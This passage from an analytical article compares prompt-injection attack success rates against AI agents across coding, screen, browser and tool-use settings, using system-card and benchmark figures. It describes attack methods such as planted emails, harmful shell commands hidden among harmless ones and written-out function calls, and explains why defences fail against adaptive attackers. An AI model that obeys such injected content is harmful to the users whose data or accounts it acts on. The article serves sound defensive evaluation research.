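These were also fixed attacks that people had written against other models, and laboratories can train against such material. After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models and on open models. A low score on the benchmark shows that a model resists known kinds of attack, but it is weaker evidence that the model would resist new ones.

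### A stronger attacker on coding and graphical tasks

Anthropic uses Shade, an attacker that learns through search and reinforcement learning. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged on the new ones, so it is well adapted to the scenarios but not to Fable 5.1. Gray Swan has also built a stronger version for coding, trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

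The table gives the results for Fable 5.1 with and without safeguards against injection. The safeguards are probes that inspect tool results and, in the browser test, a classifier that also checks actions before they run.

| Test | Without safeguards | Scenarios with a success | With safeguards | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
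| Coding, stronger Shade | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Graphical computer use, Shade | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser use, fixed attacks | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The percentages are shares of attempts, with 200 attempts per scenario in the Shade tests and ten in the browser test. On these figures, the coding agent looks about 800 times as vulnerable as the graphical one, though the two faced different scenarios and attackers.

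Coding agents are also a poor proxy for agents with structured access, because they read files and command output, which are mostly free text, and can usually run commands. The most relevant agents for this comparison call a service's functions and receive named fields. Anthropic reports no Shade results for them, so the 0.0% for tool use comes only from fixed attacks.

In the browser test, the attacks reached the agent through screenshots or page text, and Anthropic doesn't report the two separately. Red teamers had developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7. Of 1,100 attempts without safeguards, 29 succeeded. None succeeded with auto mode, which combines the probes with the action classifier. Auto mode also reduced the attack success rate from 6.04% to 0.09% for Fable 5, and from 2.09% to zero for Opus 5. But nobody revised the attacks to get past auto mode, and Nasr and colleagues found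 that defences that let very few fixed attacks through often failed once the attacker adapted to them. Anthropic's Cowork product always runs the probes, so the version without safeguards isn't on sale.

### When an older model answers instead

Anthropic runs classifiers that look for dangerous requests in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happens often in coding tests, so some of the rates for Fable 5.1 mainly describe Opus 4.8.

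| Test, without injection safeguards | Share answered by an older model | Success against the older model | Success against Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 23% | 1 of 1,653 runs | 4 of 5,471 runs |
| Coding, earlier Shade | 95% | 9.77% | 0 of 369 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | about 64% | about 89% | 0 of 2,826 |
| Graphical computer use | 10% | 1 success | 1 success |
| Browser use | 16% | 21 successes (about 12%) | 8 successes (about 1%) |

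The 89% follows from the other figures because all of the stronger attacker's successes came through Opus 4.8. The browser-use percentages come from the same kind of calculation.

The classifier routes each request to a model, and it probably diverts the attacks with the most dangerous-looking commands away from Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 may therefore have received the weaker attacks, so the zeros don't prove that it resists Shade. For someone deciding whether to use the product, the combined result for the models is the relevant figure, since the user gets whichever model answers.

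The diversion seriously complicates the comparison between coding and screen use, because the 56.87% was measured mostly on Opus 4.8 writing code and the 0.07% mostly on Fable 5.1 using a screen. Results from other Claude models help separate the effect of the model from the effect of the task. The next table shows these results with thinking on and without injection safeguards.

| Model | Coding, earlier Shade | Coding, stronger Shade | Graphical computer use |
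|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 2.50% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 0.18% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 2.25% |

Sonnet 5 gives the cleanest comparison because it answered all its own requests in the test with the earlier coding attacker. In that test, it was more than seven times as vulnerable on graphical tasks as in coding. With the stronger coding attacker, it was almost nine times as vulnerable in coding as on graphical tasks. The model and the 40 coding scenarios were the same both times, so the reversal came from the change of attacker alone.

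### How success grows with repeated attempts

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was more vulnerable on graphical tasks than on coding tasks. In Anthropic's tests at the time, no coding attack succeeded within 200 attempts, with or without safeguards. On graphical tasks without safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% within 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

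The measured 78.6% success rate after 200 attempts is well below what the earlier formula for independent attempts predicts, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ for *k* attempts. With *p* = 0.178, the predicted chance of at least one success passes 99% after 24 attempts and is practically 100% after 200.

The 78.6% figure is probably 11 out of 14. The figure with safeguards, 57.1%, is 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's graphical test of Fable 5.1 also had 14 scenarios. If so, Shade succeeded in 11 scenarios and failed 200 times in each of the other three.

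The simple formula goes wrong because it applies one average rate to scenarios that differ. If scenario *i* has its own rate *pᵢ*, the expected share of *N* scenarios with at least one success is:

$$
S(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]
$$

Suppose the rate is 22.7% in 11 scenarios and zero in the other three. The average is still 17.8%, but *S* levels off at 78.6% however many times the attacker tries. Whenever rates differ between scenarios, the simple formula overestimates success over repeated attempts.

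The same calculation for the newer models, again with thinking and without injection safeguards, shows how far the formula can be off.

| Model, graphical tasks | Success per attempt | Predicted share of scenarios broken in 200 attempts | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 100% | 79% (11 of 14) |
| Fable 5 | 2.50% | 99% | 43% (6 of 14) |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 99% | 29% (4 of 14) |
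| Opus 5 | 0.18% | 30% | 7% (1 of 14) |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 13% | 14% (2 of 14) |

Five attacks succeeded against Opus 5, all in one scenario, while two succeeded against Fable 5.1, in two different scenarios. Opus 5 therefore looks worse when counting attempts but better when counting scenarios. Anthropic regards the difference in attempts as noise, and the scenario counts are no more precise. If the 14 scenarios were a random sample of tasks, successful attacks in two of them would be compatible with attacks succeeding in about 2% to 43% of all such tasks.

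The success rate per attempt is the more useful measure when an attacker sends one email to thousands of users. If the attacker keeps targeting a single company's agent, it matters more whether any attempt eventually works, which can happen even at a rate of 0.07%.

### Figures from OpenAI, Google and newer Claude models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published results on Gray Swan's benchmark. The figures below give the chance that at least one of 15 attack attempts succeeds, averaged over all scenarios.

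| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Results by setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | computer use 4.1%, coding 0.3%, tool use 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | pooled |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | pooled |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | pooled |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | pooled |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | pooled |

The figures for the two GPT models come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The others, including the one for Google's Gemini, come from Anthropic. The test conditions differed. OpenAI reports on 1,810 attacks and tested GPT-6 Astra with safeguards enabled. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without injection-specific safeguards but with the classifiers that can pass a request to an older model.

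A pooled attack success rate can hide a large difference between settings. In the contest, 8 of the 37 scored scenarios involved computer use. If the benchmark has the same mix, computer-use scenarios account for about 0.9 of the 1.0 percentage points in Fable 5.1's pooled rate. With that mix, GPT-6 Astra's pooled rate of 8.5% could reflect a rate of 8.5% in every setting, or about 39% in computer-use scenarios and zero in the others.

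OpenAI used to publish separate injection tests for connectors, which link its models to outside services, and for search and function calling. It has dropped both because recent models score near the maximum. Those scores are a sign of progress against these attacks, but dropping the tests removes the OpenAI results closest to structured access. GPT-6 Astra now has a resistance rate of 99.79% on OpenAI's own automated test of indirect injection, up from 96.23%, which OpenAI again reports as a single figure.

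TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks typed directly into the chat seldom worked against the previous generation, while attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. These results compare hostile users with hostile content, so they don't show that tools are riskier than screens.

The figures here describe Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and shouldn't be carried over to the newer Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, describes that model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it reports. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November, and its system card also has a section on prompt injection, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

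Developers' reported attack success rates have become easier to compare. An early-2026 VentureBeat table compared three developers, only one of which had published how attack success grows with repeated attempts. OpenAI now reports results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts on the same benchmark as Anthropic.

### Why the rankings conflict

Tool use was more vulnerable than screen use in the contest, but less vulnerable in the benchmark's tests of Fable 5.1. In the Shade tests of that model, coding appeared far more vulnerable than graphical computer use. These results can all be correct, because the tests differ in much more than how the agent reads software.

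One difference is where the planted text appeared. The contest's tool-use agents often received it in a message or review that they had to read for the task. Its computer-use agents could meet it in a sidebar or an advertisement, which is easier to ignore. In VPI-Bench, success rates changed sharply with placement in pop-ups, chat messages or emails. A contest with malicious emails on the screen and malicious footnotes in the API response might have produced the opposite ranking.

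Success rates vary even more between attackers. OpenAI ran its automated attacker, GPT-Red, on an internal copy of the Gray Swan arena with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants. A setting may therefore look safe because nobody has yet built a good attacker for it. Skill in attacking one setting also doesn't carry over easily to another. Dziemian and colleagues listed the three most successful strategies for each setting, and only one, hiding a harmful shell command among harmless ones, appeared on more than one list.

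Attack success also depends on what the agent is allowed to do. A tool-calling agent can cause harm with one function call, and an attacker who knows the function can write out the whole call, including its arguments. When Dziemian and colleagues tried attacks from one model on another, injections of this kind were among the most successful, at around 30%. A screen agent may need several clicks to do the same damage, and the attacker usually can't give it the coordinates. WASP found that agents often started the attacker's task but failed to finish it. The contest reduced this problem by counting a single action on the screen, such as opening a certain address, as the harmful act.

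Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's general ability and its resistance to prompt injection, and concluded that the model family and its training matter more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a test of scientific knowledge, but their overall attack success rates were 8.5% for Gemini and 4.8% for Kimi. They also suggest that coding agents resisted attacks well in the contest because the coding scenarios, which were built from real transcripts, resembled the models' safety training. If a developer trains mainly against injections in tool results, its model will look safest with tools, while another developer's model may show the opposite pattern.

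Even the thinking setting can outweigh the choice of interface. On Shade's graphical tasks, Opus 5 had a success rate of 0.18% with thinking and 3.57% without, a factor of 20. The contest ran most models without thinking, whereas the benchmark used extended thinking for every model. (Anthropic also had to correct earlier results, because some runs labelled "without thinking" had in fact used it.)

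### What a matched experiment would look like

A matched experiment would change only how the agent accesses the mailbox. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the amount due on Norvale Paper's invoice and confirm it by email. One agent reads the mailbox through screenshots and presses "Send", and the other calls functions to search and send. Both run the same model, with the same thinking setting and no fallback. Both mailboxes contain the same email from an attacker the user doesn't know, and a program checks each outbox afterwards to see whether the agent forwarded anything to the attacker.

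For a fair comparison, the attacker needs the same budget for each agent and should revise the email separately for each. An email that works on a screenshot may not be the best one for a JSON record, so using one text for both would bias the results toward higher attack success against the agent it was written for.

The tool-calling agent should run twice, once with the whole record and once with only the sender, date and amount. Comparing attack success across the two runs would show how much protection comes from leaving out free text. A comparison of the whole-record run with the screenshot run would show whether the structured route protects the agent in any other way.

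The experiment should also report two attack success rates. One would count all runs, including those in which the agent never reads the malicious email, because a narrow search that doesn't return the email is an advantage of structured access. The other would count only runs in which the agent reads the email, to measure how well the model resists the injection.

Many scenarios would be more useful than many attempts. If an attacker breaks 30% of scenarios on one route and 15% on the other, a study would need about 120 scenarios per route to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards. It could use somewhat fewer if both agents faced the same scenarios. Anthropic's graphical test has 14 scenarios, and the contest had eight for computer use.

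Neither the contest nor the system card matches the two routes in this way. Chow and colleagues come closer by comparing a browser-only agent with one that also had APIs. The second agent kept its browser, so its lower rate shows the effect of adding APIs, not of replacing the screen. Zhang and colleagues isolated the form of the input by turning tool results into images, but their agents had no interface to operate.

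Some of the parts for a fuller test already exist. AgentDojo's agents reach their simulated accounts only through functions, but WASP uses a copy of GitLab, which has both a website and an API. Researchers could therefore show the same malicious GitLab issue to both screen-operating and tool-calling agents.
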